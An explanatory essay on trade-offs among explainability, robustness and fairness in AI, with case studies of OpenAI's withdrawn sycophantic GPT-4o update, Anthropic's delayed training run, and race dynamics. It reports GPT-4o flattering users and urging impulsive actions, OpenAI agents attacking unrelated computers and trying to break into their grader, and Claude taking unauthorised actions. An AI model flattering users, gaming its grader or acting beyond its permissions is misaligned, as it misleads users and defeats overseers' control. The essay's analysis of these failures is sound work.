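# From performance-driven to trust-driven AI: the trade-offs among explainability, robustness and fairness

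## What trust-driven AI development means

In trust-driven AI development, developers aim for several properties that together would justify relying on a system, and accept some loss of speed or accuracy, or extra expense, to get them. Performance-driven development aims mainly for higher scores on accuracy, capability or user approval. *Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021), a long survey of the field by eight researchers at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, concludes that AI needs "a shift of focus from performance-driven AI to trust-driven AI".

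Nearly all current AI rests on machine learning. An algorithm adjusts a mathematical model step by step until its outputs fit a large collection of examples, called the training data, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. A bank's training data might be a few hundred thousand old loans, each marked as repaid or not. Accuracy is the share of cases the model gets right, ideally measured on cases not used in training. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards institute's framework for managing AI risk, defines accuracy more generally as the closeness of a system's results to the true values.

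Li and colleagues credit accuracy with much of machine learning's success. It gives training algorithms a clear target and buyers a way to rank products. But accuracy is an average, so it can hide important failures. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 borrowers default. That 5 per cent is the base rate, the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true. A model that predicts repayment for everyone is 95 per cent accurate but identifies no defaulters.

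A good test score also predicts performance only on data similar to the test data. A self-driving car's camera software may work well in the sunny scenes it learned from and badly at night or in rain. This difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift. Li and colleagues also note that small, deliberate changes to an input can fool many systems, that some systems treat under-represented groups worse than others, and that some leak personal data. The consequences they cite range from biased hiring and loan decisions to deaths. A developer who measures only average accuracy can miss all of these problems.

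Their proposal extends beyond the algorithm to every stage of a product's life, from data preparation through design, development and deployment to monitoring. They argue that a failure at any stage can undermine trust in the whole. They acknowledge that the extra work means longer learning time, slower development, higher cost, or some mixture of these. They weigh these drawbacks against the long-term benefit of having everyone with a stake in a system trust it enough to keep using and developing it.

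Li and colleagues do not quantify either side of that trade-off, and the benefit depends on people being able to tell a trustworthy system from an untrustworthy one. A company that delays a product to improve it may lose business to a rival that does not. Li and colleagues concede that users cannot easily see privacy protection or transparency, and they look to the press and regulators to raise awareness. This matters more than they acknowledge, because if customers cannot see the improvement, the case for the shift is stronger for an industry under common rules than for a firm acting alone.

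There is no settled list of the properties a trust-driven developer should pursue. Li and colleagues discuss eight, including privacy, reproducibility and accountability. Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) list six in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, and NIST lists seven. Explainability, robustness and fairness appear in some form on all three lists. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of 144 papers from a workshop on trustworthy language technology, found that the field still lacks a unifying framework, so each new AI capability starts another disconnected line of research.

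### Three properties and how to measure them

Explainability is the degree to which people can understand why a system gave an output. Some models, called interpretable models, are simple enough to understand directly. For example, a small decision tree for loans might check only whether income exceeds a threshold and then whether the applicant has ever missed a payment, so anyone can trace a refusal to the check that caused it. A deep neural network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and people cannot trace its outputs this way. Researchers instead use a separate method to produce an approximate account of the output afterward, called a post-hoc explanation.

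*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) illustrates this with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME takes one refused application and makes many slightly altered copies, for example with a little more income or a little less debt. It records the opaque model's output for each copy and fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs. The weights indicate which features mattered most for similar applicants.

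Fidelity measures how closely the simple sum matches the model it is supposed to describe. In its simplest form, it is the share of nearby inputs on which the two give the same answer, so if they agree on 92 of 100 altered applications, fidelity is 92 per cent. High fidelity means that the explanation describes the model well, but it is not evidence that the model was right to refuse the loan. Fidelity also does not measure whether a person understands the explanation. Li and colleagues found no agreed quantitative test for this; researchers use interviews and questionnaires, or look at how well people perform a task alongside the system.

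Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing when inputs change or conditions differ from those in training. The change may be accidental, as when bad weather affects a car's cameras, or it may come from an attacker using an adversarial example, which is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Li and colleagues mention patterned glasses that let the wearer evade a face-verification system.

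A common measure starts from the loss, a number that grows as a model's output gets further from the correct answer. Training tries to make the loss small on the examples as they stand. For robustness, the relevant quantity is the largest loss that anyone could cause by altering an example a little:

worst-case loss at x = the maximum of L(x′, y) over all x′ within distance ε of x

Here x is the original input, y the correct answer and L the loss. The distance ε is small, perhaps a 1 per cent change in the brightness of any pixel. With the usual logarithmic loss, a model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. If a change within that limit lowers the probability to 0.05, the worst-case loss is at least about 3. Nobody can try every x′, so testers search for damaging ones, but a failed search proves little because a better one may succeed. For some models,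 researchers can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the answer.

Fairness has many rival definitions. Group fairness means equality between demographic groups on a chosen measure, and one simple choice is the accuracy gap:

accuracy gap = accuracy for the best-served group − accuracy for the worst-served group

A speech recogniser might get 95 per cent of words right for speakers with one accent and 85 per cent for speakers with another. If nine users in ten have the first accent, overall accuracy is 94 per cent, which almost entirely hides the ten-point gap.

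A developer can close the accuracy gap between groups by making the system worse for the better-served group. Two groups can also have equal accuracy but different kinds of errors, with mostly wrongful refusals in one and mostly wrongful approvals in the other. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that help improve themselves, makes the general point that neither high overall accuracy nor numerical parity is enough to establish fairness.

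### Trust and trustworthiness

Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish trust from trustworthiness because people can trust a system that does not deserve it and distrust one that does. Trust is an attitude in which the user accepts some risk, believing that the system will do a particular job. Trustworthiness is the system's actual capacity to do that job. They call the job a contract and insist that it be explicit, since a model may be trustworthy for predicting defaults but not for treating two ethnic groups alike. The operator also matters, because someone has to monitor the system and answer for its failures.

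On this account, trust is warranted only when trustworthiness causes it. The proposed test is to measure how much users trust a model, make the model worse or better, and measure their trust again. If their trust came from a polished interface, it will not change. Well-funded products often have both a good interface and a good model, so this sort of trust can turn out to be harmless, but only by luck. People who trust a system more than it deserves misuse it by relying on outputs they should have rejected, while those who trust it too little leave a useful tool unused.

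*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily the two can diverge. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions each, along with a fictitious chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came on their own, some with a paragraph of supporting detail, and some with links to sources. An "explanation" here is an argument for the answer, which need not reflect how the model reached it.

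The supporting detail persuaded people whether or not the answer was right. With no links present, it raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2 to 78.2 per cent, and agreement with wrong answers from 78.2 to 82.8 per cent. Users' own accuracy on the questions where the chatbot erred fell from 21.8 to 17.2 per cent, while their confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. (Agreement with wrong answers was high to begin with because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

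With right and wrong answers in equal number, those figures imply that explanations raised users' average accuracy from 44.5 to 47.7 per cent. But explanations also made users worse at catching wrong answers, which are the ones they most need to catch. Links to sources without any explanation cut agreement with wrong answers to 68.2 per cent and raised agreement with right ones to 73.4 per cent, for an average accuracy of 52.6 per cent, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link.

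*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on how AI affects people's judgement of their own knowledge, reports a related experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants. Longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper also cites work in which explanations helped when they showed where the model's reasoning differed from the user's.

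"Trust-driven" is a slightly unfortunate name. Li and colleagues justify the extra cost by the trust that developers will gain, but a company that took the name literally could gain trust more cheaply with fluent explanations than with a better model. The programme makes sense only if the aim is trustworthiness rather than trust, and research has not always kept to that aim. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, found a bias towards accuracy and promoting trust, with too little work on how much trust is appropriate.

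### Where the requirements conflict

Explainability, robustness and fairness often do not improve together, so developers need more than patience and money to achieve them all. Li and colleagues warn that improving separate scores one after another cannot make a system trustworthy. The conflicts between these properties take three forms, which call for different responses.

The properties that make a model trustworthy can conflict with its accuracy. Developers can make an image classifier more robust by training it on adversarial examples, but this tends to lower its accuracy on ordinary images. Restricting a model to a form that people can read may also lower its accuracy. The loss varies from task to task and has to be measured, and a better method or better data may reduce or eliminate it.

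Two properties can also conflict with each other, as Cresswell describes for fairness and robustness. A developer who wants a model to serve an under-represented group better can give that group's examples more weight in training. This can move the model's decision boundary, the line between one answer and another, closer to those examples, so an attacker can push an input across it with a smaller change. Conversely, training on adversarial examples can widen the differences in accuracy between classes of input. A team that measures only the property it is working on will not notice the damage to the other.

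Two definitions of a single property can also conflict. When base rates differ between groups, no useful model can both select people from each group at the same rate and make each type of error at the same rate in each group. More engineering will not help, because the conflict is mathematical, so somebody has to choose which definition of fairness matters for the decision at hand.

Cresswell examines every pair of five properties (the three above, privacy, and a model's ability to quantify its uncertainty) and finds documented cases in each where one harms the other. This is good evidence that conflicts are widespread, but weaker evidence of how often developers will meet them, because he selects his examples and sets aside cases where the properties help each other. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes the conflicts to requirements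 that a model stay stable under different and incompatible sets of changes.

Whether a developer faces a real conflict between properties depends on the alternatives available. The Pareto frontier, a concept from economics, is the set of options where one property can't be improved without worsening another. Suppose a bank has three candidate models with these invented scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy gap between groups | Accuracy under attack |
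|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 9 points | 40% |
| B | 91% | 3 points | 45% |
| C | 90% | 5 points | 70% |

On accuracy and the gap alone, model C is worse than B, so a bank that uses C can switch to B and give up nothing on either measure. A and B are both on the frontier. Moving from A to B narrows the gap by six points but lowers accuracy by three, so the bank has to choose which matters more. A developer who says that fairness reduces accuracy may be right, as with A and B, or may be using a model like C, where both can be improved at once.

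With the last column included, C returns to the frontier because it is far more robust than the others, and switching from C to B now means giving up robustness. Leaving a property out of the comparison can make a model look pointless when it is the best available on that property. The frontier also shifts as the technology improves. A new model with 94 per cent accuracy, a three-point gap and 70 per cent accuracy under attack would beat all three, and the bank would no longer have to trade one property for another.

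The frontier alone does not determine which model to use. According to NIST, this kind of analysis can reveal a trade-off and its size, but how to resolve it depends on the values at stake and needs a justification that others can inspect. One practical method is to set minimum standards. A bank that requires at least 90 per cent accuracy and a gap of no more than four points would choose B, and any disagreement would then be about whether those thresholds were right.

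### Accuracy as a ground for trust

Many people, especially in medicine, think this approach undervalues accuracy. A diagnostic test is worth relying on because it finds the disease. If a hospital screens 100,000 people for a cancer that 1 per cent of them have, an opaque model that detects 95 per cent of cases misses 50 patients, while a readable model that detects 90 per cent misses 100. Other things being equal, choosing the readable model for its explanations means missing 50 more cancers, and some of those patients may die as a result.

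Medicine has long worked without the kind of explanations that critics ask of AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Explanations have also led doctors astray. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because of a plausible theory about how breast cancer returns, until clinical trials showed the theory to be false. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* uses the term "Validation View" for the position that follows, which is that the more accurate and reliable a tool proves in testing, the less it needs to be explainable. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* considers decisions about whether further treatment is worthwhile, a harder case because a lack of openness is itself a major cause of disputes with families. The paper allows that even here, an opaque system's drawbacks might be outweighed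 if it were more accurate than current methods.

Much of this is compatible with the trust-driven position. NIST treats validity and reliability as necessary for trustworthiness, and it calls both accurate but opaque systems and inaccurate but transparent ones undesirable. Jacovi and Miller accept that trust can be warranted without insight into a model's reasoning, as when patients trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. But they point out that such trust is really trust in the test. It is warranted only if the test data have correct labels and resemble future cases, conditions don't shift much afterwards, and the score measures what the user cares about.

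Defenders of explanation point to cases where those conditions do not hold. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* rejects the comparison with drugs and prefers one with X-ray machines, which only specialists may operate because the operator has to recognise and control the ways they can go wrong. The paper accepts that explainability sometimes reduces performance and argues that the choice should be made case by case. Other authors doubt that accuracy and readability have to conflict.

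The objection from accuracy is strongest where outcomes are easy to check and conditions are stable, as in much medical imaging. A blanket demand for readable models seems harmful there. The objection gives much less reason to compromise on robustness or fairness. A hospital that relies on a measured accuracy of 95 per cent needs to know whether that figure will hold with next year's scanner, and whether it is 97 per cent for one group of patients and 80 per cent for another.

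## Two company decisions: a withdrawn ChatGPT update and a delayed training run

In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that users had liked in tests, then withdrew it within days because it flattered them. The company had treated users' approval as a measure of quality. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, announced that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safety and security. Anthropic had to judge how cautious it could be when its competitors might be less cautious.

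### How ChatGPT came to flatter its users

The update changed GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the new version complimented users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this behaviour, called sycophancy, as the pursuit of human approval by making responses look better instead of improving them.

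OpenAI trains its chatbots in three stages. It first trains a base model to predict text, using a very large collection of writing. It then trains the model to imitate good responses written by people or other models. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely.

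The ratings often come from human preferences, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a score r. The usual formula links scores to choices like this:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

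If two responses have the same score, the predicted chance is 50 per cent. If A scores one point higher, it is 73 per cent. Training finds the scores that best fit the choices people made. Developers then train the chatbot to write responses with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

This procedure doesn't check whether a response is true, so truth matters only to the extent that the people choosing can recognise and prefer it. If they don't know the answer, or like being agreed with, the reward model learns to give high scores to responses that sound right or agree with the user. Reinforcement learning then makes those responses more common, so a slight bias in people's choices can become a strong tendency in the chatbot. Kim and colleagues' participants agreed more often with wrong answers when the chatbot added supporting detail, so a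 reward model trained on their choices would probably have favoured wrong answers that include such detail.

OpenAI combines several reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI still considers this signal useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the update also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data, and the company believes these changes and the new signal together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

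An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw, and the model can either point out the flaw or praise the plan. Two signals score each response from 0 to 1, and the developer takes a weighted average.

| Response | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total, weighted 80:20 | Total, weighted 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
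| Praises the plan | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Training favours the honest response with the first set of weights and the flattering one with the second. It switches to the flattering response when the thumbs signal has more than 37.5 per cent of the weight. Below that point, a developer could increase that weight several times without changing which response training favours. This fits OpenAI's report that each change had looked beneficial individually, although the company calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't give the actual weights.

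### Good test results and vague warnings

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of everyone else. The users who received the new version seemed to like it.

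The warnings came from staff whose job is to talk to new models before launch. Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its launch process included no test for it. OpenAI launched the update despite these concerns because the numbers were favourable, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

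The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and by which responses users prefer. Because the update had trained the model on thumbs ratings, a favourable result was likely whether the model had become more useful or just more flattering. A developer who trains on a measure needs a different measure to check whether the training worked, and the expert testers were the closest thing OpenAI had to one.

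OpenAI released the update over two days, ending on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This is only a partial remedy, because long-term satisfaction still measures approval. It may catch flattery that people come to regret, but someone who follows bad advice may never learn that it was bad.

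The changes in the longer account seem more important. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, consider trials with volunteers before some launches, and explain the known limitations of even minor updates. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. This is a move from performance-driven to trust-driven development, because the company agreed in advance to reject some models that users prefer.

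There is some evidence that it helped. In *Introducing GPT-5* (August 2025), OpenAI reported that its next main model gave sycophantic replies to under 6 per cent of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5 per cent. The company noted that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction, but said it had made other measurable gains at the same time. Approval and honesty therefore did conflict, but OpenAI had not been on the Pareto frontier.

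### Preference training and other kinds of trustworthiness

Training on preferences can have side effects other than sycophancy. In April 2024 Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju published *More RLHF, More Trust?*, which measured how training language models on general-purpose human preferences affected five aspects of their trustworthiness. They tested four open models before and after the training, the largest with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

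| Benchmark | Average change after preference training |
|---|---|
| Recognising morally wrong actions | 31% better |
| Agreeing with stereotypes | 150% more often |
| Answering truthfully | 25% worse |
| Leaking private information | 12% more often |
| Producing toxic text | little change |

The stereotype figure is a relative change, so a model that agreed with 20 out of 100 stereotyped statements before this training would agree with 50 afterwards. One plausible reason is that training for helpfulness makes a model more likely to agree with whatever it reads, including prejudiced statements. The training data came from people choosing the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. Nobody had asked them to reward truthfulness or privacy as such, and the improvement in ethics did not carry over to either.

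These models are tiny by 2026 standards, and companies now use many more reward signals, so we can infer little about current chatbots from the percentages. The more lasting finding is that improvement on one aspect of trustworthiness is poor evidence of improvement on the others.

Research on larger models has looked mainly at flattery. Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who had a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its responses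 as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

Cheng and colleagues compared finished products with people, so they cannot tell how much of the flattery came from preference training. But their experiments show that the problem isn't limited to careless raters or small models. People preferred the version that gave them worse guidance, and a company that trained on those preferences would get more of that guidance. The company might also gain customers, so competition could make honesty harder to sustain.

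### Anthropic's delayed training run

OpenAI could undo its mistake quickly because it still had the old model and the problem was visible within days. Anthropic's decision concerned a model that did not yet exist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data.

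Amodei gave two main reasons for the delay. Anthropic wanted better security for its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model. It also wanted better alignment, meaning models that more reliably act as their developers intend. The company had decided that its next generation of models required a higher standard of both than it then had. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects.

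According to Amodei, no particular incident caused the delay. But incidents had shaped his thinking. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued for slowing the whole industry and cited a case in which a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that was grading them. This behavior is related to flattery but more dangerous, since in both cases a system pursued a good score at the expense of what the score was meant to measure.

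Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modeled the delay's effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in this model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

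These figures measure different things. Six weeks is a long time for one company to hold back a training run, and Anthropic may lose customers as a result. But its other research has not stopped, so its staff can keep improving their methods during the delay. The run that starts in January should therefore begin with better methods than one started in November, and recover much of the lost time.

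Lifland's group rates another of Anthropic's measures more highly. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. If Anthropic did this throughout the period of rapid progress that the group expects, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later, according to the group's forecasting model. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The two results are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and forecasts of this kind are very uncertain.

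Even so, Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain as much time as he wants. In September he wrote that an extra year or two, used for alignment research, could greatly reduce the risk. They calculate that a 60-day wait, the lower end of what he wants the law to require, would gain 126 days. Lifland thinks even a year or two would be far too little. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years and probably an agreement with China, so companies should pause AI research as soon as possible to make time for negotiations.

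The case for the delay therefore depends mostly on what Anthropic does with the six weeks. A model that arrives two days later but is much harder to steal could be well worth the delay, and comparing arrival dates alone would miss that benefit. However, outsiders can't yet tell whether the benefit is real. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one reader asked whether the company might have just reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement, which offers some reassurance, but less than an inspection would.

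### The dispute over Anthropic's safety claims

Twelve days before Amodei's announcement, a coalition of scientists, lawyers and technology executives had published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, led the effort. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories included both safety researchers and people who want AI developed as fast as possible, along with the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

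The centre mainly accuses Anthropic of inconsistency. It says the company is racing to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while warning that this could escape human control. *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports a further accusation that Anthropic presents this work to investors as a core advantage. The centre also says that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills and, in February, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models improve.

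The statement was deliberately timed to appear on 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public and raised more than $81 billion. The critics' concern relates to Jacovi and Miller's distinction between trust and trustworthiness. If a reputation for safety attracts investors, staff and customers, a company has a reason to maintain that reputation whether or not it continues to act safely.

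Amodei's defence is that a careful company at the front of the field makes the whole field safer, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some recruits choose the company because of it and tell the firms they turned down. In his experience, those firms then become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the press can have a similar effect. He also says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He rejects a general halt because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that companies can build it safely.

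Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that a company that stays in the lead also speeds up everyone else. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that competitors copy Anthropic's speed as well as its precautions. He believes the precautions are inadequate, so he considers this a bad trade. He adds that, as Amodei admits, a company in second place can still set a good example.

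One of the LessWrong readers put numbers on Anthropic's reasoning. Suppose the company thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of things going well if it develops advanced AI quickly, but only 60 per cent if a competitor does. Stopping alone would then make the world less safe. The arithmetic is right, but it relies on the company's opinion of itself. Executives at a rival firm could reverse the two estimates, giving each firm a reason to hurry because of the other.

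The delay answers some of this criticism, since it was costly and Anthropic wasn't forced into it. It doesn't answer the complaint about the abandoned pledges, because a company can end a voluntary slowdown whenever it chooses.

### When restraint by one company fails

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why a company might abandon such a pledge. Companies normally have good reasons to make safe products, because unsafe ones drive away customers and lead to lawsuits and regulation. These incentives are weaker for AI when customers can't judge how safe a product is, when the harm falls on other people, or when the law has not caught up. A company may then spend less on safety than it would like to, because it fears losing to a competitor that spends even less.

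A simple game with two firms illustrates the difficulty. Each firm can take care or rush. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for firm A, then for firm B, counting both profit and the risk of a disaster.

| | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A rushes | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B takes care, A gets 6 by taking care and 8 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by taking care and 3 by rushing. So A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore rush and get 3, though each would get 6 if both took care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If A alone then switches to taking care, A loses 2 points, B gains 5, and the race continues.

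Good intentions and mutual trust can't solve this version of the game. Even if A is certain that B will take care, it still gets more by rushing. Something has to change the numbers. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield identify five things that make cooperation more likely:

- more confidence that the other firm will cooperate
- a larger benefit when both cooperate
- a smaller loss for a firm that cooperates alone
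- a smaller gain for a firm that exploits the other's restraint
- a worse outcome when neither cooperates

The most direct method is a legal penalty for rushing. With a penalty of 3, the payoff from rushing falls from 8 to 5 against a careful rival, and from 3 to 0 against a rival that also rushes. Taking care is now better in both cases, with payoffs of 6 and 1. This is the argument for binding rules such as the EU AI Act.

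Customers and employees can have a weaker version of the same effect. Suppose enough of them avoid a reckless company that rushing against a careful rival pays 5, while the other numbers stay as they were in the table. Each firm now wants to take care if the other does and to rush if the other rushes, so its expectations matter. If A thinks that B will take care with probability p, its average results are:

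taking care: 6p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 5p

rushing: 5p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 2p

Taking care is better only if p is greater than two thirds. Firms can also reduce the loss from being careful alone, for instance by sharing safety research so that care costs less. If this raises the payoff from being careful alone from 1 to 2, the threshold falls to one half. Amodei's Race to the Top is an attempt to make such changes through the market. It could succeed if reputation matters enough to customers and recruits, but the experiments on flattery suggest that people may reward the wrong thing.

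The events of 2026 only partly fit the game. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI paused some work after finding that its upcoming model might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it too had slowed parts of its training after Claude took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

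Both companies slowed down without a law requiring it, contrary to the prediction in the first table. One reason may be that a serious accident would hurt the company that caused it more than the table shows. Another may be that the pauses were short, and a company risks less by pausing when its main rival has just done the same. These decisions don't suggest that either company would accept a year's delay on its own.

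People inside the industry seem to agree. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that the summer's pauses were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

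Verification matters because the companies face the same choice repeatedly. In the original table, a company that breaks a mutual understanding gains 2 points in that round, but loses 3 points in every later round if its rival responds by rushing from then on. If each round has at least a 40 per cent chance of being followed by another, keeping the understanding is at least as good for the company as breaking it. The threat of retaliation works only if the rival can see that the understanding was broken. It also fails if one round could decide the race permanently, as some people expect from recursive self-improvement.

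As the first step in his plan, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, so they can check whether the company keeps its promises. Anthropic has since begun working with them. This access makes Anthropic's restraint easier for others to believe, but it does not let Anthropic see what its competitors are doing, so Amodei wants governments to require the same access at every leading company.

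## A readable pneumonia model and readable language models

Outside evaluators can check a company's promises by reading its records and questioning its staff, but a model is harder to check if nobody can follow how it reaches its outputs. One remedy is to build models that people can read. For tables of patient records, such models can be almost as accurate as ordinary ones, but a readable language model currently needs at least a hundred times as much computing power as an ordinary one of similar ability.

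### A rule that was true and dangerous

In the mid-1990s a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models the researchers could train. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues explained why the project still rejected the neural networks.

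One of the competing methods produced if-then rules that anyone could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment more than offset the added risk.

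The rule became dangerous only when someone used it to decide whom to admit. The records show how often patients died with the care they received, but the hospital needs to know how often they would die at home. Suppose, using invented figures, 5 per cent of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 25 per cent would die without it. A model trained on the records would estimate their risk at 5 per cent, well below the overall death rate of about 11 per cent, and the hospital would send them home. Ordinary testing would not catch the mistake, because the asthmatic patients in the test data had also received intensive care. A model that used the rule would therefore score better than one that ignored it.

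The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive treatment, and a network could then have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project therefore used logistic regression, a simple model that gives each feature a single weight. It too had learned that asthma lowered the risk, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

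That caution meant giving up a lot of predictive performance on one of the project's two datasets. The researchers measured performance by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, so the readable model misranked about nine more of every hundred such pairs. On the other dataset, the gap was only about 0.02.

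Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to that second dataset with a better kind of readable model. The dataset covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and records 46 features for each patient. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. They also tried predicting which of nearly 300,000 hospital patients would be readmitted within 30 days, using 3,956 features for each patient.

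| Model | Readable | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

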